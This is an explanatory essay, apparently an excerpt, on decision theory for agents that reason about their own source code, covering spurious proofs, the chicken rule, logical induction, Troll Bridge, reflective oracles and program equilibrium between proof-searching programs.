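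Let X be the sentence "if the agent outputs 1 on what supplier() returns, then world() = 5, and if it outputs anything else, then world() is at most 5". The program supplier() searches through all proofs in S until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. X and supplier() refer to each other, which the quine trick allows. Suppose X is provable. Then supplier() finds a proof, and the agent verifies it and returns 1. The world program returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its condition is false. So if X is provable, X is true, and S can prove this from the source code. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that 1 is its best output, and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

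The supplier lets a proof refer to itself. A proof about what the agent does with that very proof can't quote itself in full, because it would have to be longer than itself, but it can name a short program that produces it, and the supplier is that program. Using a supplier also answers the objection about search order. The supplier looks only for X, and the agent accepts any valid proof, so it doesn't matter what else S proves.

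Slepnev concludes that an agent needs more than a source of always-valid mathematical arguments, since valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. He is more troubled that someone might build a bad proof searcher by accident. Suppose the branch of world() that returns 10 first runs a long calculation. The natural proof that this branch is better has to include the calculation, so it becomes long. The spurious proof doesn't involve that branch, so it stays about as short as before. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

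*Decision Theories* (2012), the first part of a series about a tournament between programs that read each other's source code, considers some quick repairs. One could forbid the agent to prove anything about its own output, but a statement about numbers may encode that output in a way the agent doesn't recognise, and no program can recognise all such encodings. The agent could instead prove only how its opponent responds to each move and look up the payoffs in a table, but somebody would have to supply a table it can trust, and it could still find spurious proofs about its opponent's response. In a tournament, a rival who had seen the agent's code in advance might exploit the flaw by planting material that steers the agent to spurious proofs about every move except the one that suits the rival.

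### The chicken rule and the halting oracle

Vladimir Nesov found a more robust repair in 2011. Before considering any consequences, the agent checks for each output whether S proves that the agent will not give it. If so, the agent gives that output at once. People who work on the problem call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

If S is sound, the agent never applies the rule, because doing so would make a theorem of S false. But the rule still changes what S can prove. A sound S can't prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, so S can't use that statement to prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0."

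Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which he based on an idea of Nesov's and his own, builds a complete agent around the rule:

1. If S proves that agent() is not a, for some output a, return a.
2. For each output a, find a utility u such that S proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u". If there is none for some a, give up.
3. Return the output with the highest u.

Slepnev proves that this agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, and so takes only the opaque box. The proof has two lemmas.

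Lemma 1: S proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". Both follow from the source code of world() alone.

S proves no other utility for either output (Lemma 2). Suppose S also proved "if agent() = 1, then world() = 42". Since world() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, S could combine this with Lemma 1 and prove that agent() is not 1. Then the chicken rule would apply, and the agent would return an output that S had proved it would not return. That can't happen if S is sound. The same argument works for output 2.

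In step 2, the agent finds only 1,000,000 for output 1 and 1,000 for output 2, so it returns 1. In the five-and-ten problem, it finds 10 and 5, and takes the $10. The agent returns whichever output S proves is best, if there is one. Slepnev considers this a satisfactory notion of optimality for a deterministic world, because determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". An observer who assumes that S is sound can work out what the agent will do, but S can't even prove Lemma 2, because a system that proves it can't prove something has proved its own consistency.

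However, no computer can run this agent. If S is sound, a search for a proof that agent() is not 1 never succeeds and never ends, because there are always longer proofs to try. The agent can't distinguish a search that will never end from one that hasn't ended yet. Slepnev therefore gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given search would ever stop. No program can do this for every search, because the halting problem is undecidable. The model defines the right choice, which real programs could at best approximate.

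Benson-Tilsen has other misgivings about the rule. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and an agent able to edit its source code might not keep the rule. But he also proves that, for his agents, the only search order that guarantees the best result, whatever the actions yield, starts with the highest possible utility for every action. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, since a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible.

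*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a hypothetical agent that pictures the number it will choose just before choosing, and at no other time, so that a brain scan can reveal the choice. This case poses a problem for extending the rule from proofs to ordinary evidence, because if the scan showed that the agent was about to take the $10, the rule would require it to take the $5.

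The chicken rule also leaves some misleading conditionals provable. In one variant of the world program, taking the $5 still pays $5, and taking the $10 pays $10 unless S proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing. A program that simply returns 10 gets $10, since a sound S doesn't prove that it returns anything else, but Slepnev's agent takes the $5. S can prove that if the agent takes the $10, it does so because of the chicken rule, which applies only if S has proved that the agent doesn't take the $10. (The proof of this again uses Löb's theorem.) So S proves "if agent() = 10, then world() = 0", without ever proving that agent() is not 10. The agent therefore compares 0 with 5, although taking the $10 would have paid $10.

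### Searching only up to a limit

The agent doesn't need the oracle if the length of its proofs is limited. It can look for consequences in proofs of up to n symbols and apply the chicken rule to proofs of up to slightly more than 2n symbols. If it found two different utilities for the same output, joining the two proofs would give a proof that the agent doesn't give that output, short enough to trigger the rule. So if S is sound, the agent finds at most one utility for each output. If the natural proof has at most n symbols, the utility the agent finds is the natural one. A computer could run this agent, but it would be extremely slow.

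The limit on proof length, n, is hard to choose. Slepnev calls it a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines it. Someone who has studied the world program can make n large enough for it, but the agent was meant to cope with worlds its programmer had never seen, and for any n there is a world in which the natural proofs are longer. There, the agent has no reliable utility for at least one of its options. Dropping the limit and stopping at the first utility found for each output doesn't solve this, because that utility may be spurious.

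### Modal agents

Between November 2014 and March 2015, a series of posts building on *A primer on provability logic* took another approach. Provability logic is a system for reasoning about statements of the form "S proves A", and it contains Löb's theorem as an axiom. A modal agent is one whose choice can be written as a formula of this logic, so the choice depends on the world only through what S proves about it. A mechanical procedure can often determine what such an agent does without searching through proofs.

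The modal version of the updateless agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks its actions in order and takes the first one for which S proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. It doesn't need an explicit chicken rule, because it starts with the best outcome. If S proved that the agent doesn't take some action, S would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then either take that action, which would make S unsound, or take another action that does lead to the best outcome.

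The main positive result concerns fair decision problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's action and not on the code behind it. If S can prove that a problem is fair, then we can add some true statement to the axioms of S so that the modal agent gets the best outcome any agent could get. This statement can be a table of what each action leads to. With the table, S proves that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome. S cannot also prove that some action leads to a better outcome, because the agent would then take that action and, since the enlarged S is also sound, get an outcome that no agent can attain.

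The result looks trivial if the axiom already contains the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* removes most of this worry by showing that the agent needs only a sufficiently strong axiom of consistency, not a table. The weakest of these axioms states that S is consistent, the next states that S doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on. For every fair problem of this type, the agent does as well as possible once the axiom is strong enough. But the required strength differs from problem to problem, so the programmer again has to choose a number without knowing which worlds the agent will meet.

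No modal decision theory gets the best outcome on every fair problem. For any such theory T, there is an "evil" problem that computes what T would do in it, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. T therefore does worse than a program that does the opposite of T. This is arguably a minor defeat, since the other program succeeds because it does a calculation slightly too hard for T, and an agent with a stronger consistency axiom can also solve the problem. It also isn't obvious that T had a better option, because T would get the second-best outcome whatever it did.

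Problems that involve prediction are harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent can output a or b, and it faces two worlds. In the first, the outcome is good if S proves that the agent outputs a there. In the second, it is good if S proves that the agent outputs b there. A program that always outputs a does well in the first world, and one that always outputs b does well in the second, but no modal decision theory does well in both. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every provability question the agent could ask would have the same answer in both worlds, and the agent would give the same output in both. S can prove this. So if S also proved that the agent outputs a in the first world and b in the second, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this sort can do.

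Giving the predictor a stronger proof system doesn't solve the problem. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an "escalating" agent, which begins with Peano arithmetic and adds another consistency axiom for each successive proof search. Even a predictor with far more of these axioms sometimes can't work out what the agent does. In some worlds where the predictor succeeds, a program that always gives the same output does better than the agent.

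### Replacing the agent with a variable

All these difficulties arise because the agent reasons about its own source code. A simpler method is to replace every call to agent() with a variable x. In the five-and-ten problem, x = 10 gives 10 and x = 5 gives 5. Neither calculation involves the agent's source code, so Löb's theorem can't be used to produce spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this method evaluates every policy correctly if the world responds only to what the agent does. He keeps the harder version because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

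An agent that can't do this loses out in the Prisoner's Dilemma, much as it did against agent2() in Newcomb's problem. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use, both get 2 if both cooperate and both get 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let the opponent be twin(), a program that gives the same output as agent() but has a different text:

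```
def world():
    return payoff(agent(), twin())
```

Replacing agent() with x gives payoff(x, twin()). Defecting is then better by 1 whatever twin() returns, so an agent that reasons this way defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1.

An agent that leaves its code in place can prove that twin() = agent(), so it concludes that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and it cooperates.

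One could try replacing both calls with x. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes something similar. The agent numbers its decisions, and for each action it imagines a copy of itself that takes that action at the decision with the current number and otherwise behaves as before. A commenter observed that this seems to solve the problem by restoring a clean boundary between the decision process and everything else. But someone would first have to find every copy of the agent, including twin(). According to a comment on Slepnev's model, anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem the proofs were meant to solve.

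### When is an impossible supposition correct?

A counterpossible is a conditional about what would happen if something impossible were true. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a deterministic agent needs counterpossibles, and they think some of them make good sense. For example, people can work out how encryption on the internet would fail if P were equal to NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose solution is easy to check were also easy to solve). That reasoning would still seem right even if someone proved that P and NP are different. But standard logic gives no reason to prefer its conclusion to any other drawn from the same supposition.

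Proof search avoids this question as long as the agent can't prove which of its options are impossible. Soares and Fallenstein show what can happen otherwise by asking the modal algorithm about a different program, one that always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. The algorithm starts with outcome 3 and happens to consider Med before High. S easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". The algorithm then reports that Med would have been the program's best action, when it was High. So the method can fail to identify what another program should have done, even in a trivial case. It works for an agent that reasons about itself only because the agent's choice depends on the proofs, which keeps S from ruling out the agent's options in advance. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling and doubt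 that logical implication is the right way to formalise the idea.

Readers of Slepnev's post suggested two tests for telling sensible conditionals from silly ones. Under the first, a conditional is silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its first half or by proving its second half on its own. Slepnev answered that one can tamper with the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on details of the system that have nothing to do with the decision. Under the second, a conditional is sensible if one can prove it without knowing anything about how the agent works, as in Lemma 1. This seems sufficient, but it can't be necessary, because the useful conditionals in the game against twin() depend on two particular programs giving the same output, and one has to look inside the agent to see that.

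Mathematicians seem to know which counterpossibles are correct in at least one area, the theory of relative computability, which studies what one could compute with the help of a solution to some unsolvable problem. Jenny (2018) discusses this theory in *Counterpossibles in Science*. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of logic is valid. Still, he argues, it is true that if there were such an algorithm, there would also be one for the halting problem, and false that there would then be one for all of arithmetic. The standard view in philosophy makes both statements true, because what they suppose is impossible. Jenny's examples count against that view, but they don't give an agent what it needs. They rely on a precise theory of oracles, which settles what changes along with the supposition and what stays the same. No comparable theory settles what else changes if a given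 program returns 5 instead of 10.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory but concedes that it still has this gap. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it returned a different output, and how that would affect other algorithms and logical statements. They aren't sure that these questions are meaningful or that a satisfactory general method exists. They think a better account of logical uncertainty could plausibly help, since a reasoner who knows a program's code may still be unsure what it returns.

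## Does predicting itself work better than proving things about itself?

An agent that can't prove what it will do can still assign a probability to each of its possible actions and compare their expected values. The expected value of an action a is its average utility weighted by probability, which is the sum, over all utilities u, of u × P(action = a and utility = u) / P(action = a). In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent only has to expect more from taking the $10 bill than from taking the $5 bill. It doesn't need a proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10, so it might cope with worlds in which the relevant proofs are too long to find.

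### Agents outside and inside the world

The standard theory of such agents treats them as separate from the world. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, and he sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives in the real world, so her decisions and the brain that makes them are part of what she is trying to predict. This makes her an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it reasons about.

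AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts with a probability for every computable environment (roughly, every environment that a program could simulate), updates these probabilities on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no program can do what AIXI does, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

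An embedded agent faces several problems because its model of the world has to include itself. It is smaller than the world, so it can't store a detailed model of it, let alone many rival models. A program can obtain its own source code with the quine trick, so access to the code is not the obstacle. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent could even know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them.

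The truth may also be missing from the agent's list of hypotheses. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and updates these probabilities on evidence. Bayesian reasoning usually assumes that the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero, which game theorists call a "grain of truth". Without one, the agent still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but its probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and it may get causes and effects wrong.

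A model inside the world can also change the world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road under construction, while the builders look at each map and deliberately build a different route, so no map is accurate.

We already saw the last problem in evidential decision theory. An agent that is certain of what it will do divides by zero when it calculates the expected value of doing anything else.

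### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent could avoid that division if it were uncertain about its own output, but probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about facts that logic already settles, and the output is one of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

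According to Demski and Garrabrant, starting with rough probabilities and updating them on each new proof works badly, because no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that follows from a theory as rich as arithmetic. None of the agent's initial hypotheses is therefore correct, and its probabilities oscillate wildly as it learns more mathematics.

Logical induction replaces the laws of probability with a weaker requirement. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. It is efficient if a program can compute its trades in polynomial time (roughly, if the work doesn't grow too fast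 as the days go by). A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it.

Suppose a reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for larger and larger n. A trader could sell one share for each n. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, it would gain an average of 40 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. So the price can't stay at 50 cents. If no efficient method predicts the digits better than that frequency does, the price has to approach 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. For the same reason, a logical inductor's prices come to reflect that "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" can't both be true before they show which one is.

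Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that meets the requirement, and proved that its probabilities become consistent in the limit. It also learns what its own current probabilities are, and learns to treat its future ones as more accurate. An agent with access to its own source code seems to need this, since "agent() = 10" is one more statement that needs a probability. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't make decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

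### Bets on actions that the agent never takes

The obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it face the same decision every day and take the option with the higher expected value. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how such an agent, choosing between $5 and $10, can take the $5 every day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it all on two conditional bets, one that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and the other that it gets less than $5 if it takes the $10. The trader has enough money to set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet was correct, and the second is cancelled because the agent didn't take the $10, so the trader gets that stake back. It has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

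This is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof. In the market, a wrong prediction about an action loses money only if the agent takes that action. The agent could avoid the problem in this example by giving probability 1 to whatever it has proved, since "the $10 pays $10" has a short proof. But probabilities were meant to handle decisions where the agent can't find such proofs.

The usual remedy is forced exploration. On a small fraction of days, say 1%, the agent ignores its expected values and picks an action by a rule that it can't predict. The bets on the $10 then sometimes count, the trader who bet against it loses money, and the agent comes to take the $10 except on some exploration days. The agent must not know when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration days as a special case and learn nothing about other days.

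Exploration is risky because some actions are disastrous even once. A deeper problem is that an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. She might gain from a random theft, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but she wouldn't get the job if she had a policy of stealing.

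This error becomes permanent in a version of Newcomb's problem from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent keeps whichever bill it takes, and it also receives a larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor has no more information than the agent, so the prediction is the agent's own probability of taking the $5. Suppose the reward is $100 times that probability. On an exploration day, the agent's random pick doesn't affect the prediction, so taking the $10 always earns $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 nearly every day. If exploration makes it take the $5 on 1% of days, it gets about $11 a day, whereas an agent that took the $5 on 99% of days would get about $104. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

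Forced exploration removes the main appeal of evidential reasoning. The agent compares actions by what they indicate, but its only data on the action it avoids come from days when it was forced to take that action, and on those days the action indicated nothing.

The same post describes a second obstacle. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows a secret bit b, which a powerful predictor does not know. When b is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 whenever b is 0. When b is 0, the agent can't get the reward, so the $10 looks better. When b is 1, it is too late to change what the agent would have done if b were 0. The agent therefore always takes the $10 and never gets the reward. Updateless decision theory would solve this by choosing a policy using the probabilities the agent had before it learned b. Nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor,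 whose early probabilities are poor guesses because it hasn't yet done much mathematics.

### Troll Bridge

Agents that use probabilities still run into Löb's theorem, as shown by Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem, which rests on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10, and taking the worse route through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a stupid reason, a troll under it will blow it up, which is worth -10.

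The agent has a probability distribution P that gives probability 1 to whatever S proves and 0 to whatever S refutes. It follows these rules:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(don't cross) = 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the higher expected value, and don't cross if they are equal.

The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule and prevent division by zero. The troll regards rule 1 as the stupid reason, so he blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

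Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is -10".

1. Suppose S proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed either because of rule 1 or because crossing had the higher expected value under rule 3.
3. S proves X, so P gives X probability 1. Under rule 3, the expected value of crossing would be -10, which is less than the 0 for staying off the bridge. So the agent didn't cross because of rule 3.
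4. It therefore crossed because of rule 1, and the troll blew up the bridge. The utility is -10.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if X is provable, then X. They use only the rules of the agent and the troll, so S can carry them out as well.
6. By Löb's theorem, S proves X.

The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross. Yet if S is sound and P gives probability 0 only to what S refutes, rule 1 never applies. An agent with the same rule 1 that assumed crossing was safe would have crossed safely and got 10.

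The agent above refuses to cross because it has proved that the bridge would blow up if it did, not because it is too cautious about a small risk. It never weighs the two outcomes, so it would refuse even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a unit. An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of its crossing for a stupid reason would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 - 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and cross. A proof-based agent's refusal is easier to justify. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if S is inconsistent, and no consistent S can prove its own consistency, so the agent couldn't have proved that the bridge was safe.

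The agent's mistake is to treat its own action as a symptom of an internal fault, much as an evidential decision theorist does when she gives up smoking because of the lesion. The agent reasons, "if I crossed, something would have to be wrong with me, and then the bridge would explode". This sounds sane, but a chess player who thought this way could reject a good move because only someone mad would play it, when the move looks mad only because she never plays it. She has to work out what the move would do on the board before she can judge it.

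Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll counts random crossings as stupid too. A logical inductor that explores may cross successfully for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses, gets a good result, and keeps crossing.

Whether every logical inductor must fail is less clear. *passing troll bridge* traces the argument to the link between proving X and acting on X. In the standard construction, a trader that has seen a proof of X can bet as much as it likes on X, because it can no longer lose. Its bets swamp everyone else's, so the agent believes X and refuses to cross, which is what Löb's theorem needs. (By the same argument, a proof that the $10 pays $10 could ruin the rich trader who favours the $5, and the post therefore doubts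 that a rich trader can keep the agent taking the $5.)

The post limits how much each trader can bet at a time and adds a rich "enforcer" that keeps buying shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. A safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying put 0.5, so these purchases keep the expected value of crossing slightly above that of staying put. The enforcer's bets count only when the agent crosses, and then it nearly always wins, because the bridge explodes only on exploration days. A proof of X would no longer guarantee that the agent believed X, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

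This repair works by weakening the link between proof and belief. Someone also has to choose the enforcer and give it enough money, which assumes that crossing is right. One step remains unproved, a version of the result that a gambler who plays a losing game eventually goes broke. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky", but it shows that an agent can respect logic in the long run without being open to every argument of this kind.

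### Modelling agents of equal power

A world may also contain other agents that are just as good at reasoning. AIXI's hypotheses leave them out, because a world with a second AIXI in it is not computable. Adding the missing agent to the hypotheses doesn't solve this. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might follow. The first player's best reply to the strategies on her list may be missing from the second player's list. If the second player adds it, his own best reply may change to one that is missing from the first player's list, and so on. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the best replies to the strategies on them.

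Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, make this possible. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than q?" even when the machine consults the oracle. An ordinary halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't consult it.

The oracle avoids contradiction even when a machine does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, which makes the machine output 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow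 the oracle to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold.

A program that does the opposite of any prediction defeats every deterministic predictor, as in the halting problem, but not this one. The solution is like game theory's solution to rock-paper-scissors, where each player randomises so that the opponent gains nothing by predicting them.

With such an oracle, one can define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle. The agent is also such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of its kind. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right values, though it gives no sign of when it has settled. Demski and Garrabrant regard this approach as a very general solution to the grain-of-truth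 problem. They add that its agents are part of the world they reason about, but still need unlimited processing power and know everything that follows from their beliefs.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

AIXI with a reflective oracle can model agents as powerful as itself, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues drop this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its observations. An embedded Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each universe and updates these probabilities twice at every step, first on the action it has just taken and then on what it observes. The version that plans optimally uses its predictions conditional on each action to pick the policy with the highest expected reward.

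Meulemans and colleagues keep these conditional predictions defined by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent gives every possible history of actions and observations a probability above zero. It's enough for the agent to consider one universe in which everything happens at random. This prevents division by zero without a chicken rule, but it doesn't make the predictions sensible. If the agent gives taking the $10 some probability only because of that random universe, its estimate of what taking the $10 yields also comes from that universe.

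Because the agent updates on its own actions, they can be evidence about other agents. Take one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the game against twin(). Suppose the agent considers four universes:

| Universe | Similar players | Unrelated players |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.05 | 0.25 |

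With the first set of probabilities, the agent's cooperation raises the probability that the other player cooperates to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. With the second set, the agent learns nothing about the other player from its own action. Cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, so it defects. The correlation in the first case comes only from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and neither player's action causes the other's in any of the universes.

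Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing the probability of a universe with the product of the separate probabilities of the agent's policy and its environment. If the two values are equal for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a standard Bayesian agent that stands outside its world. They argue that the values should usually differ, because agents often share an origin (animals share genes, and several AI systems can come from the same base model) or arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. A prior that favours short programs also makes the values differ, because a universe has a shorter description if two agents in it share code.

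This is evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues explicitly adopt. They set functional decision theory aside because it is hard to formalise for an agent that acts many times. Because their agent reasons evidentially, it only needs to think that similar agents probably act alike, and doesn't need a proof that twin() = agent() or access to the other player's source code. But the standard objection to evidential reasoning still applies, because the definition doesn't distinguish an opponent who reasons as the agent does from a lesion that is merely correlated with the agent's choice.

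The main convergence theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that for some constant C > 0, the agent's probability for any history is at least C times the true probability. Under this condition, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge to the true ones with probability 1. When several such agents play a repeated game, each ends up with a policy that is best given its own beliefs and with nearly correct predictions of how the game will go. Unlike standard game-theoretic equilibria, these outcomes can include cooperation between similar players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

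The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior to include the truth also changes the truth. Self-AIXI, a related model that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions separately from its environment. Its convergence to AIXI depended on a grain of truth that they hadn't established, and Wyeth and colleagues supplied one in 2025 using reflective oracles. In the same year, Wyeth and Hutter studied another related model, "joint AIXI", which predicts actions and observations together, as an embedded Bayesian agent does, but uses only the hypotheses of ordinary universal prediction. Those hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn from certain sequences. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with reflective oracles and also with a new "reflective universal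 inductor", a predictor that can reason about programs that use it.

Even with a grain of truth, the theorem covers only what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian agent may believe that any departure from its policy would bring catastrophe. Such an agent never departs from its policy, so it never tests that belief. The theorem does not rule this out for an embedded agent. One that starts out convinced that the $10 is worthless can take the $5 forever, correctly predicting that it will take the $5 and get $5, and never see any evidence against its view of the $10.

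## What changes when other programs can read its source code?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent's code, and the agent moves last. Two programs can also read each other's code before either moves. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each hand in a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". As in the game against twin(), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

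The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the standard solution concept for such games, program equilibrium, in 2004. It is a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. In the ordinary game, defecting is always better by 1, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When programs can read each other, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither reacts to what it reads. But there are also equilibria in which both programs cooperate.

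### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's source code with its own, which it obtains with the quine trick. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

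CliqueBot's weakness is that a single extra space in the opponent's text makes it defect. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard proposed such a program in BASIC, and R. P. McAfee proposed one as a formula of recursion theory. These two programs would defect against each other. Programmers could give their programs lists of acceptable opponents, but they would then have to anticipate one another's programs.

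A program can run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither finishes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a solution in which each program has some chance of acting without running the other. Even if that chance is small, the chain of simulations eventually ends. A program can instead look for a proof of what its opponent will do.

### Two programs that look for proofs about each other

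FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in S that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Unlike the proof-based agents discussed so far, it ignores the payoffs and doesn't try to prove what would follow from its own output. If S is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Slepnev showed in 2012 that they cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues give a proof that also works if the two programs have different source code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot1 cooperates with FairBot2", and let B be the sentence "FairBot2 cooperates with FairBot1".

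1. By the text of FairBot2, if A is provable, then B. By the text of FairBot1, if B is provable, then A. S can prove both of these conditionals.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both B and A follow. So S proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

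The same kind of reasoning led the five-and-ten agent to take the $5. Here it leads to a good result because FairBot's programmer chose an action that benefits both players.

Two FairBots are in equilibrium, since a player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 instead of 2. Unlike CliqueBots, they can be written in different programming languages and still cooperate. They can even use proof systems that contradict each other, as long as both can prove everything that some common system proves, and that system is strong enough for the argument.

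FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 where it could have had 3. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a waste, though it may seem decent. For example, someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect other people, and the virus can stay mild or mutate into something dangerous. This can be modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

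Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but proving this takes a stronger system than S. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. S can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent S would prove everything. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom "S is consistent" for the second test. It then cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

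### Proofs of limited length

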